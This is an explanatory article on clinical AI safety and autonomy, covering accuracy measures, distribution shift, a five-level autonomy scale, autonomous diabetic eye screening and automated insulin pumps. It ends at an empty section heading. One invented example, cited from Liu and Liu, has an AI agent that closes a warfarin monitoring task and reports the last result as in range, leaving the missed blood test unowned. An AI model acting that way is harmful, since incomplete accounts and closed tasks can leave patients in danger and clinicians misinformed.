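# Safety and ethics of clinical AI, and when it should act without a doctor

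## Why medical AI raises particular safety and ethical questions

Clinical AI is software, built on machine learning, that diagnoses, predicts, advises on or carries out patient care. In machine learning, a program derives its rules from past examples, such as scans or patient records, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. Most clinical AI still assists clinicians by producing a number or a paragraph, and a doctor or nurse decides what to do. In a few places the software acts autonomously, meaning it carries out a clinical step without a clinician approving that case beforehand. How much autonomy it should have is an open question, and the answer depends at least as much on how medicine works as on how capable the software is.

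A diagnostic system estimates what a patient has now. For example, one deep-learning model checks recordings of a normal heartbeat for signs of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes. A predictive system estimates the risk of a later outcome, such as needing a permanent stoma (an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body) after colon cancer surgery. Both examples come from *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), a guide to testing such models.

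Medical AI now routinely gives advice. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), nearly 40% of responding US physicians reported using AI at work to summarize research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points from 2024. The newest use is letting AI act. Utah has let an AI system renew prescriptions, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post on the state's draft clinical AI law, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

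The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 1,614 such devices on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list. As of September 2026, none of them used generative AI, so the FDA has not authorized any chatbot that doctors consult at work as a medical device.

### Measuring accuracy

A single figure for accuracy is of little use in medicine, because a test can miss a disease or wrongly detect one, and the two errors rarely do equal harm. Van Calster and colleagues explain the standard measures using ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. They ran it on 894 women, of whom 434 had cancer, and counted a probability of 10% or more as high risk. ADNEX rated 414 of the 434 women with cancer as high risk (a sensitivity of 95%) and 296 of the 460 women with benign tumours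 as low risk (a specificity of 64%).

Both figures take as known whether the patient has the disease. A doctor looking at a flagged patient doesn't know that yet, and needs the probability that a flagged patient has the disease, which is called the positive predictive value. ADNEX flagged 578 women and 414 of them had cancer, so its positive predictive value was 72%.

That 72% belongs to a group in which about half the women had cancer. Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence, the share of people tested who have the condition. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a clinic gives it to 1,000 people:

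| | Prevalence 30% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 300 | 10 |
| Of these, correctly flagged | 270 | 9 |
| People without the condition | 700 | 990 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 70 | 99 |
| Everyone flagged | 340 | 108 |
| Positive predictive value | 79% | 8% |

The software is identical in both columns. At 1% prevalence, though, eleven alarms in twelve are false. To get back to 79% the specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.8%. This matters because most serious conditions are rare among the people whom one would like to screen automatically. Plain accuracy hides the problem completely: at 1% prevalence, a program that cleared everybody would be right 99% of the time and would never find a patient. (The table also flatters the test a little. In practice sensitivity and specificity tend to move as well, since people at a screening visit have earlier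 and milder disease than people in a hospital ward.)

All these figures depend on the threshold between high and low risk, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that a model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one. ADNEX reached 0.91, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

But the AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if a programming error divided every ADNEX probability by 100, the AUROC would not change, but women almost certain to have cancer would fall below the threshold for extensive surgery. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and how often the event happens, would expose this error. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should have the disease. ADNEX did less well on calibration. Its probabilities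 for the 894 women added up to about 353 cancers, but 434 of the women had cancer.

### Why medicine is hard for software

Diagnoses in the ADNEX study were easy to check because all the women were due for surgery and a pathologist could examine what the surgeon removed. Most patients whom a test clears go home, and if they do have the disease, it may be found two years later in another hospital, or never. Similarly, when a doctor treats a patient because of an alarm and the patient stays well, the record does not show whether the treatment worked or the alarm was false. A developer can therefore have millions of records but too few reliable answers to learn from.

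The records also document people's care, and reflect their health only indirectly. A blood test is in the file because someone was worried enough to order it. A person who could not get an appointment has a short file, which a learning algorithm can treat as a sign of good health. In *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, Yang, Liu and Liu (2026) describe two ways past inequality enters a model through such records: too few patients from marginalized groups in the training data, and proxy variables, which are measurements that stand in for something else and carry racial or economic disadvantage with them.

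A medical AI model may also perform worse when it moves to a new hospital. Distribution shift is a difference between the patients or data a model was built on and those it is used on. The new hospital may have older patients, another make of scanner or a different way of writing notes. Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance after a modest change in patients, equipment, workflow or wording. Some models can handle a large shift with little loss of performance, but a brittle one may fail after a software update to the scanner. Nobody can tell from the original results whether a model is brittle, so researchers insist on external validation, which means testing it on patients from places or times that its developers did not use.

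ADNEX held up only partly on newer patients. Its developers used patients from 1999 to 2012, while the 894 women were seen between 2015 and 2019. The model still ranked the women well by risk, but the probabilities it gave were too low. Van Calster and colleagues could largely fix this with a simple statistical correction, but only because they knew the true outcomes. The same correction cannot fix poor ranking.

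Shift also happens in one place over time, where it is easy to miss. Yang and colleagues describe a "silent failure" in which software keeps running normally but becomes less useful because the population, the data feeds or the staff's routines have changed. Hospitals and regulators mostly learn of harm through incident reports, and a slow decline may produce no incident that anyone would think to report.

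Finally, some errors cannot be undone, and it is not always obvious which. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) distinguishes reversibility, which is whether someone can take back a single action, from recoverability, which is whether someone can still steer the patient's whole course toward an acceptable outcome.

Their invented example is a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner that needs regular blood tests because too much causes bleeding and too little allows clots. The patient is travelling when a test is due. An AI agent, software that carries out a series of steps by itself, reschedules the test, continues the usual dose, reports that the last result was in range and closes the task. Each step is defensible and easy to reverse. But closing the task may delete the only reminder, leaving nobody responsible for the missing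 test. The patient can then end up in danger even though no single step was a mistake. An operation, by contrast, is irreversible, but there may still be many ways to correct problems afterwards if someone is monitoring the patient and other treatments exist.

In the warfarin case, three things run out as the weeks pass: the patient's physical reserve, the time in which staff could reach the patient, and useful information, since an old blood result becomes a weaker basis for decisions. Liu and Liu present this as a framework that still needs testing, and they offer no measured thresholds. The distinction still seems right, and it implies that checking each of an agent's actions one by one would not have caught the problem.

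The margin for error is smallest when software moves something physical. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (2026), by the same two authors, covers uses such as surgical assistance and repositioning patients, where an error can injure someone immediately and permanently. They argue that proven competence is necessary but not enough, and that what a machine may do should also depend on whether people can detect a plausible failure, interrupt it, reverse or compensate for it, and limit its consequences.

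### The duties at stake

Clinicians have a duty to avoid harm, do good, respect the patient's informed choice, treat people fairly and answer for their mistakes. Medical AI makes all of these duties harder to fulfil, sometimes in ways that better software would not fix.

Drawing the line between high and low risk requires a judgment about how bad each kind of error is, which data cannot settle. A hospital that uses a 10% threshold for ADNEX accepts that up to nine women with benign tumours will have the more extensive operation for each woman with cancer who has it. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians in different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable, which correspond to nineteen needless operations per cancer and three for every two cancers. They add that the right weight for each error may vary with the patient's preferences. A surgeon can discuss these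 with her and adjust the threshold, but software acting alone would apply the same threshold to everyone unless somebody had designed it to ask.

An accurate model does not necessarily help patients. No AUROC cutoff establishes that a model is useful, and Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit instead. Net benefit is the share of patients the model correctly flags minus the share it wrongly flags, with wrong flags weighted by their harm relative to the benefit of a correct one. A useful model must have a higher net benefit than either treating everyone or treating no one. At a 10% risk threshold, a wrong flag counts one ninth as much as a correct one, and ADNEX scores 0.44, compared with about 0.43 for giving every woman the extensive operation and zero for treating no one.

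In this group and at this setting, a model with an excellent AUROC of 0.91 is therefore only slightly better than using no model. The improvement is still worthwhile, as it is equivalent to about 13 fewer needless extensive operations per 100 women with no extra cancers missed, but few readers would guess how small it is from the AUROC. A high score can be similarly misleading for AI agents. Liu and Liu cite a benchmark on which agents completed 93% to 100% of their tasks, while the quality of their triage (sorting patients by urgency) ranged from 32% to 88%.

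To make an informed choice about AI in their care, patients must at least know it is being used. Kikuchi (2026) reports in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, published by the Pew Research Center, that about 72% of US adults think it extremely or very important that a doctor or other provider tell them when AI plays a part in their care. Telling them once may not be enough when software manages care over months, because someone who is happy for an AI agent to book appointments may object when it starts to change doses.

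Liu and Liu would therefore let patients narrow or withdraw their permission as they go, through a channel that does not depend on the agent itself. On their view, a clinician's approval does not replace the patient's, and a patient's willingness to use the system is not evidence that it is safe. They add that when no doctor is available to take over, a patient who keeps using the software does not consent to it merely by continuing.

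A model can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated for one group, so good overall figures can hide unfair treatment. The first step in fixing this is to measure accuracy separately for each sex, age band or ethnic group. Deciding what counts as fair is harder, and some definitions conflict. Exclusion can also happen before the model makes any prediction. Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious optimism*, give the example of a triage robot that fails to recognize that a patient is hard of hearing or speaks with an accent. They questioned twenty people in the UK, seventeen of whom placed themselves in a minority or marginalized group. All twenty had some concern about such social harms, though most were hopeful about medical AI in general. A sample of twenty people chosen for their variety cannot show how common these worries are, but it is good evidence that they exist.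 Accuracy tests would not detect some of the harms they worried about, such as being disbelieved or treated without empathy.

Responsibility for an error is hard to assign because so many parties are involved. One company develops a model, another builds it into the records system, a hospital sets it up and a clinician uses it. Yang and colleagues note that harm may come from the way these parts interact. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, argue that AI upends the traditional ways courts assign fault for a wrong diagnosis or treatment.

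The review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* separates three things that people tend to treat as one: doing a task, having the authority to decide on it, and being accountable afterwards, which includes investigating, informing the people affected and putting things right. Most of the studies in the review measured how well software did the task. None of them tested what happens to patients who seek redress after an AI error. The review also warns that a required signature does not show that the person signing had the time, information or power to change anything.

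There is also a duty not to withhold a system that would bring care to people who otherwise get none. An AI system should not be compared with a good doctor when the patient has no doctor. Liu and Liu accept that narrowing what the software may do "can also cause harm" where timely care from a clinician does not exist, and they write that regulators should judge restrictions against the realistic alternative.

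The places with the fewest doctors are also the least able to rescue a patient when the software makes a mistake. A missed blood test matters less in a town with a laboratory and an emergency department. Tying the software's freedom to local rescue capacity would deny poorer areas a service that might have helped them, but ignoring rescue capacity would leave their patients with more of the risk. Liu and Liu want health systems to strengthen rescue capacity where they can. That is sensible but slow, and until it happens someone still has to choose between these two approaches.

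### Five levels of autonomy

Arguments about whether AI should "replace doctors" tend to go wrong because they lump together very different arrangements. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR) in November, proposes a five-level scale, A0 to A4. The names in the table come from the paper, but the examples, all about a patient with high blood pressure, are invented.

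| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Software charts the patient's readings for the past year beside the current guideline. |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Software suggests a higher dose. The doctor decides and writes the prescription. |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Software prepares the new prescription, which goes to the pharmacy only once the doctor has approved it for this patient. |
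| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Software renews an unchanged prescription by itself if the drug is on an agreed list and recent readings are normal, and passes every other request to a clinician. |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Software runs the treatment for months, changing drugs and doses and ordering tests as new readings arrive. |

The boundaries between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3 matter most. At A2, the software begins to prepare actions that can take effect once a clinician approves them, so a careless click has consequences that a careless glance at a suggestion did not. Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, argues for software at about this level, an "AI Resident" that prepares low-risk, routine packages of work for a clinician to review. From A3 on, the software acts autonomously, without a clinician approving each case.

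The test is whether a person authorized this action for this patient before it happened. A system that sends a message to the patient unless a nurse objects within an hour looks supervised, but it belongs at A3 because nobody has to approve the message. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also draws its critical line where advice becomes delegated execution, which suggests that the boundary isn't just the preference of one pair of authors.

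A level on this scale applies to a particular task and action within a particular workflow, not to a whole product. All five examples in the table could be functions of one program, and the same function changes level if a clinic switches off the approval step. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes one algorithm that acts alone on some cases and only supports the clinician on others. Judging whether a system is safe to act alone therefore requires specifying the action, the patients, and what happens next if the system is wrong.

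A system's level on the scale is also not a safety rating, since Liu and Liu state that sorting systems this way does not establish that any of them is reliable. They leave it to independent researchers to find out whether different people would even assign the same level to the same system. They treat greater autonomy as optional, and A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task. One of those levels may suit the case of the woman with an ovarian tumour, because her surgeon has time to look at the number and she may have her own views about which mistake she would rather risk.

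## Diabetic eye screening: software that diagnoses alone

In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the eye and reports a result without a clinician reading the pictures. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorized in any field of medicine. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells it as LumineticsCore. Two competitors, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, also have FDA clearance, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*.

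Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The vessels bulge, leak or close up, and in the advanced, "proliferative" stage, fragile new ones grow. Fluid can also collect in the macula, the part of the retina responsible for sharp central vision. This is called macular edema. The UK review *Diabetic Eye Screening Attendance Among Minority Ethnic and Other Inequality-Affected Populations* explains that the disease may progress before a person notices symptoms. Health services therefore screen people with diabetes even if they see well.

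Diabetic eye disease is best treated early, but many people never have the exam that detects it. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that the disease causes more than 24,000 people in the United States to lose vision each year, and that fewer than half of patients with diabetes have eye exams as often as recommended. The exam usually requires a separate trip to an eye specialist, but IDx-DR allows it to be done at a primary care office.

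### From photograph to result

A clinic staff member photographs each eye twice, once centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and once on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. The staff who took the photographs in the trial had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training.

One algorithm assesses only the quality of the photographs. It checks their focus, exposure and colour balance, and whether they cover the right part of the retina. The operator knows within seconds whether to retake them. After three failed attempts, the operator puts in drops that widen the pupils and tries up to three more times. If those attempts fail too, the software gives no diagnosis.

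A second algorithm searches acceptable photographs for the lesions that an eye doctor looks for: microaneurysms (tiny bulges in vessel walls), haemorrhages, and exudates (fatty deposits from leaking vessels). Each kind of lesion has its own detector, and another machine-learning program combines their outputs into one answer. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that a small disturbance in the image is less likely to change the answer because the detectors partly overlap. They also argue that this design should lower the risk of racial bias, because the lesions look the same in people of every ethnic group.

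The clinic then gets one of two results, either to refer the patient to an eye care professional or to rescreen in 12 months (Retinal Physician, *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*). The threshold for referral is "more than mild" retinopathy, which means level 35 or higher on a standard severity scale, or macular edema. Below that threshold, US guidelines recommend only a yearly check. On the A0 to A4 scale, reading the photographs fits A3, bounded delegated action, because no clinician confirms the diagnosis. The physician still receives the result and, if it is a referral, advises the patient to see a specialist.

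### The trial behind the authorization

Between January and July 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten US primary care practices. None had previously been diagnosed with retinopathy or had symptoms such as blurred vision. IDx, the company behind the software, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff had a stake in its success. As safeguards, an outside firm locked the software before the first patient arrived and held the images and results where IDx could not access them.

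After the clinic's staff had finished, a certified photographer took a second set of pictures with a different camera. These were wide stereoscopic photographs covering more than twice as much retina, along with an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which measures the thickness of the retina. Three readers at an independent centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's answers. In all, 819 people had both a grade and a result from the software:

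| | More than mild retinopathy | None or mild | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software referred | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software cleared | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The raw sensitivity was 87.4% and the raw specificity 89.5%. Partway through the study, the team began seeking out people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases. The published figures of 87.2% and 90.7% come from a statistical model that adjusts specificity for this change in recruitment. The software gave a result for 96.1% of the people whose images the Wisconsin readers could grade.

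The software beat its preset targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, though only narrowly for sensitivity. The formal statistical test was only whether sensitivity exceeded 75%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be somewhat below the target. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop to the stricter reference standard, the novice photographers and a less selected group of patients.

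Even so, 87% looks high compared with doctors' results. Abràmoff and colleagues cite older studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, measured against the same severity scale.

Most of the 25 missed cases were at the milder end. The software identified all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy and everyone at level 43 or above. It did less well on macular edema, which is harder to see in an ordinary photograph than on an OCT scan. With the OCT results included, it missed 4 of the 51 people whose disease threatened their sight.

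### Why the FDA let it work alone

The FDA weighed the consequences of mistakes as heavily as their frequency. Its decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, reasoned that a false alarm leads to an eye exam, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway. A missed case is more serious, but retinopathy progresses slowly, so the next screening offers another chance to find it, and some patients the software wrongly clears will see an eye specialist in the meantime.

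The argument about misses is weakened by its reliance on patients coming back, since the case for the software is that more than half of them don't keep to the schedule. Patients who have just had an all-clear may also feel less need to see a specialist. The FDA responded by using the software's labelling to advise clinics to strongly encourage these patients to test again.

The software's task is narrow. It gives one yes-or-no result for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and the 2018 authorization covered photographs from only one camera model. It does not check for any other disease. In the trial, it gave a negative result to 6 people with enlarged optic cups, a possible sign of glaucoma, and 13 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration. A specialist might have noticed these, which is why the label carries a warning to patients not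 to rely on the software for other conditions.

The algorithm stayed fixed throughout the trial, so the results apply to the product that the FDA authorized, which would not be true of a program that kept revising itself. The company also had to specify in advance how large a software change would require a new submission to the agency. A later version uses a handheld camera that takes one picture per eye and covers less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the new study that the company ran for this version at eight primary care sites.

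The software also protected patients by abstaining, or giving no result. Of the 33 people whose photographs it rejected, 10 had more than mild retinopathy, a slightly higher share than among those who got a result. Under the label's instructions, clinics should immediately retest patients who get no result, or refer them. A clinic that treated "no result" as "no disease" would have sent those 10 home.

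The manufacturer also accepts liability for the diagnosis. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that it does so by contract, in place of the clinician, and calls the arrangement exceptional. A family doctor who cannot interpret a retinal photograph cannot check the software, so it would be odd to blame that doctor for a wrong reading. The arrangement seems sound because it holds the party that can correct the software liable for its errors. Presumably it does not cover a clinic that receives a correct result but fails to tell the patient.

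### Google's system in Thai clinics

Even when software safely declines to give a diagnosis, this can cause problems if photographs are often poor and specialists are scarce. Google met both problems in Thailand, which had only about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses there photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, whose answer could take ten weeks. Google's software was more than 90% accurate and could in principle answer within ten minutes.

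Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses using the system at eleven clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid time off. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought the rejected picture showed a healthy eye, and some lost time trying to retake or edit it. The software ran on remote servers, so slow internet also held up the queue. One nurse described a morning when patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

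The first photographs may have been about equally bad in the US and Thailand, although the American software appeared to work and the software used in Thailand didn't. In the US trial, 23.6% of participants needed drops before IDx-DR could give a result. The Thai figure counts images rather than people, so the comparison is rough. Staff in the US trial got results from most of those exams by using drops, waiting up to half an hour and trying repeatedly, which a nurse with a long queue has no time to do.

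Google's team responded by having eye specialists review rejected photographs alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This uses specialists' time efficiently, because they look only at cases the software has declined, and it can spare some patients an unnecessary trip.

The software's main problem was not its accuracy, which was high in a larger study in Thailand's national programme. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients and found a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for sight-threatening retinopathy, according to the summary in *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*. Even so, 31.5% of patients were referred, whether for disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. Retina specialists checked every image as a precaution,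 so the study is good evidence of accuracy but did not test the software working alone.

### Whether more people get examined and treated

The strongest evidence on access comes from a randomized trial in Baltimore. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes. One group had an IDx-DR exam during a visit to their diabetes clinic. The other got a referral to an eye specialist, with a scripted explanation and a handout on how to arrange the exam. All 81 people in the AI group completed an exam, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group within six months. The software isn't authorized for patients under 22, so a retina specialist also read every image. Abràmoff, who has ties to the maker, was a coauthor.

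The 100% completion rate is less surprising than it looks, because the exam took about ten minutes and the participants were already in the building. A clinic that took the same photographs and sent them to a human reader would probably have completed almost as many exams. Wolf and colleagues considered that comparison but chose referral because it is the standard of care. Organized screening with human readers had already achieved high participation in England, where the programme invites every eligible person and 82.7% of those invited in 2017–2018 took part.

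Autonomous software has one clear advantage over a distant reader because patients learn the result before they leave. The 2025 review *Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a trial in Rwanda in which software flagged 275 patients, and researchers randomly assigned them either to hear the result at once or to wait for a human grader's advice. Of those told at once, 51.5% went to their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. That is a useful gain, but almost half of those told at once still did not go.

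In Baltimore, 16 of the 25 young people whom the software flagged (64%) saw an eye specialist within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the referral group, but the comparison is uneven because the flagged patients had just heard that something might be wrong, while the others knew only that they were due for a check. About the same number from each full group saw a specialist, 16 of 81 in the software group and 18 of 82 in the referral group. The software helped by picking out the people who most needed to go. None of the 18 from the referral group turned out to have the disease.

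Adults may follow up less often. In one US cohort from the 2025 meta-analysis *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, which used IDx-DR alongside human graders, 35.5% of patients attended follow-up within three months, against 12% in the comparison group. More patients can be lost at this stage than the software misses. If it flags 87 of every 100 people with the disease and 64% of those go to a specialist, only about 56 of the 100 get there.

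### False referrals

In the 2018 trial the positive predictive value was 73%, so about one referral in four was unnecessary. The trial deliberately sought out people with high blood sugar, which raised that value. Among the 500 participants recruited before or outside that search, 97 (19%) had more than mild retinopathy. At that prevalence, the published sensitivity and specificity imply a positive predictive value of about 69%.

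Young patients had far more false alarms. When a retina specialist reviewed the Baltimore images, the software's estimated sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 78.9%. Those figures imply that about 15 of the 25 flagged patients did not have the disease. That share is high partly because retinopathy is less common at that age. Reflections in the eye may also contribute. Abràmoff and colleagues note that the inner surface of a young retina is often highly reflective, and that software can mistake the reflections for exudates.

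More recent studies in ordinary clinics also find many false alarms. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026), the software identified patients without retinopathy well, but a high share of its positive results were false. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many specialist appointments are available. An unnecessary exam does little harm in a city with plenty of ophthalmologists, but in a Thai province it may take an appointment from someone who is losing their sight.

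A second test can filter out some of these referrals. HealthDay's *AI-OCT-Based System Noninferior for Diabetic Macular Edema Detection* (2026) reports on a randomized trial in 276 patients with suspected macular edema. Adding an AI reading of an OCT scan after the first screening was no worse than standard practice and could reduce unnecessary referrals, but the clinic needs an OCT scanner.

Accuracy figures also depend on the grading rules. In a Dutch study that the 2025 review describes, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% by one set of criteria and 68% by another. Regulators also can't assume that similar products perform alike. In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (2026), the DAIRET system found only 59.5% of patients with any retinopathy. Finding any retinopathy is harder than the task set for IDx-DR, because it includes mild disease, which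 usually needs no referral.

### Differences between groups

The 2018 trial found no significant effect of sex, race or ethnicity on the software's sensitivity or specificity. This is reassuring, but only 198 participants had the disease, so the trial could easily have missed a gap of several percentage points between groups. Wolf and colleagues add that differences in retinal pigmentation could bias this kind of software, though they regard IDx-DR itself as free of racial bias.

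Differences are clearer among the people excluded from the accuracy figures. Of the 892 participants who completed every procedure, 73 lacked either a usable grade from Wisconsin or a result from the software. In this group, 48% had cataracts, other clouding of the lens, or a lens that nobody could grade, compared with 10% of those in the analysis. Black participants made up 47% of the excluded group and 28% of those analysed. Abràmoff and colleagues describe the racial difference as not significant, which is hard to reconcile with the counts (34 of 73 against 231 of 819). Many of these failures occurred at the reading centre and did not involve the software. Still, some groups could be less likely to get a result even if the software is equally accurate across groups for people who do get one.

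Recent evidence on access favours the software. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (2026) compared 393 patients who came to the Wilmer Eye Institute at Johns Hopkins through AI screening with 3,352 who were referred by their primary care provider. It linked AI screening with more visits by patients at high risk of poor eye health. The researchers focused on African American patients and those with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026).

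The Ophthalmologist's *AI Boosts Diabetic Eye Care Access* points out that the study used existing records from a single health system, so it cannot establish that the software caused the difference. Johns Hopkins Medicine describes the sample as people who had visited the institute, so it can show who arrived by each route but leaves out patients the software flagged who never came. In the Baltimore trial, the flagged patients who missed their follow-up were more often Black and on Medicaid, but there were only nine of them, so this could be chance.

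## Insulin pumps that set their own doses

Automated insulin delivery goes further than eye screening because the software carries out the treatment itself. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood, and must take it for life. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar), which can lead to seizures and unconsciousness. Blood sugar climbs when the dose is too small, and someone who gets no insulin can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, in less than a day. The right dose changes with food, exercise, illness and sleep.

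A sensor under the skin measures glucose, a control algorithm calculates the insulin dose, and a pump delivers it through the skin. The algorithm adjusts delivery every 5 to 10 minutes, according to the review *Closed-loop therapy*. At the faster rate, it makes 288 decisions a day, far more than any clinician could approve. This fits A3 (bounded delegated action) on the A0 to A4 scale, because the clinician and patient agree on the settings and the software doses within them.

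Most of these algorithms do not use machine learning, so strictly speaking they fall outside clinical AI. The same review lists the usual types. Model predictive control simulates how different doses would affect glucose and picks the best one. Proportional-integral-derivative control responds to how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. Fuzzy logic applies rules of thumb such as "high and still rising". These methods are still useful evidence about autonomy, because they have dosed a dangerous drug in people's homes for years.

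### One control cycle

As a simplified example, suppose a woman's pump normally gives her 1.0 unit of insulin an hour, which is her basal (background) rate. One unit lowers her glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and her glucose should stay between 70 and 180. The algorithm forecasts her glucose half an hour ahead and doesn't change the rate if the forecast is between 110 and 160.

At 3:00 p.m. the patient's glucose sensor reads 160 mg/dL, up from 154 five minutes earlier. At that rate, her glucose would reach 196 by 3:30. The algorithm subtracts 10 for recent insulin that hasn't taken effect yet, which gives a forecast of 186. Because that is too high, it doubles the pump's rate to 2.0 units an hour until the next reading. In those five minutes she gets about 0.17 units instead of 0.08. The extra insulin will eventually lower her glucose by about 4 mg/dL.

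At 3:05 the sensor reads 158. The same calculation now gives 136, and the rate returns to normal. If the 3:00 reading was wrong, the mistake changed her glucose by 4 mg/dL, which she would never notice.

Small doses protect her only from brief errors. If the sensor read too high for a whole hour, twelve doubled doses would add up to one extra unit and lower her glucose by 50, from a true level of 110 to 60. Nobody can remove insulin from the body, so the algorithm has to track how much is still active.

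### Limits, fallbacks and meals

Manufacturers therefore build limits around the algorithm. The pump caps the dose whatever the forecast, and suspends insulin when the algorithm predicts low glucose. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes how pumps could withhold insulin automatically before they could add it automatically. The FDA's *Product Classification* database still has a separate entry for controllers that only suspend and resume delivery.

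A lost sensor signal needs a different response, because the algorithm has no new glucose readings on which to base doses. The Omnipod 5, another automated pump, switches to a limited mode after 20 minutes without readings and gives no more than the preset basal rate, according to the clearance documents that Innolitics reproduces. Full automation resumes with the next valid reading. The preset basal rate is a good fallback because it is a treatment in its own right, and pumps used it before automation. Alarms alert the user to problems that need attention, such as a blocked tube.

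Some of the largest insulin doses of the day still depend on the user's estimate of a meal. Insulin given under the skin works slowly, so a dose that starts only when the sensor detects rising blood sugar after a meal comes late. In most systems, the user enters the carbohydrates before eating, and the pump gives a larger dose at once. With one system, the iLet, the user enters only that a meal is coming and roughly what kind. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a systematic review, points out that people often forget these entries or guess wrong.

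### What the FDA requires

In December 2019 the FDA created a category for these algorithms, which it calls interoperable automated glycemic controllers. The company Tandem Diabetes Care had applied with its Control-IQ software. "Interoperable" means that the controller can work with sensors and pumps from other companies. The category belongs to class II, the middle level of risk, and has its own list of requirements, or special controls. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets them out, and the main ones address these problems:

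| What could go wrong | What the FDA requires |
|---|---|
| The dose is wrong for the patient | Clinical data from the people who will use the device, in realistic conditions |
| The sensor or pump is not good enough | Connections only to sensors and pumps cleared for this use, unless the FDA accepts an alternative |
| The connection drops | Tests showing that treatment stays safe during and after the interruption |
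| The user makes a mistake | A study of whether intended users can operate it safely, and a training plan |
| Children respond differently | A warning against use in children, except where evidence supports it |
| Nobody can reconstruct a failure | A stored record of commands, alarms, malfunctions and lost connections |

Manufacturers must also agree in advance who will handle complaints, report injuries and investigate them, which matters when different companies make the sensor, the algorithm and the pump. The FDA can also require manufacturers to collect data after the product goes on sale, to look for rare harms. None of the special controls requires a clinician to check individual doses.

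### From the 2019 trial to fully closed loops

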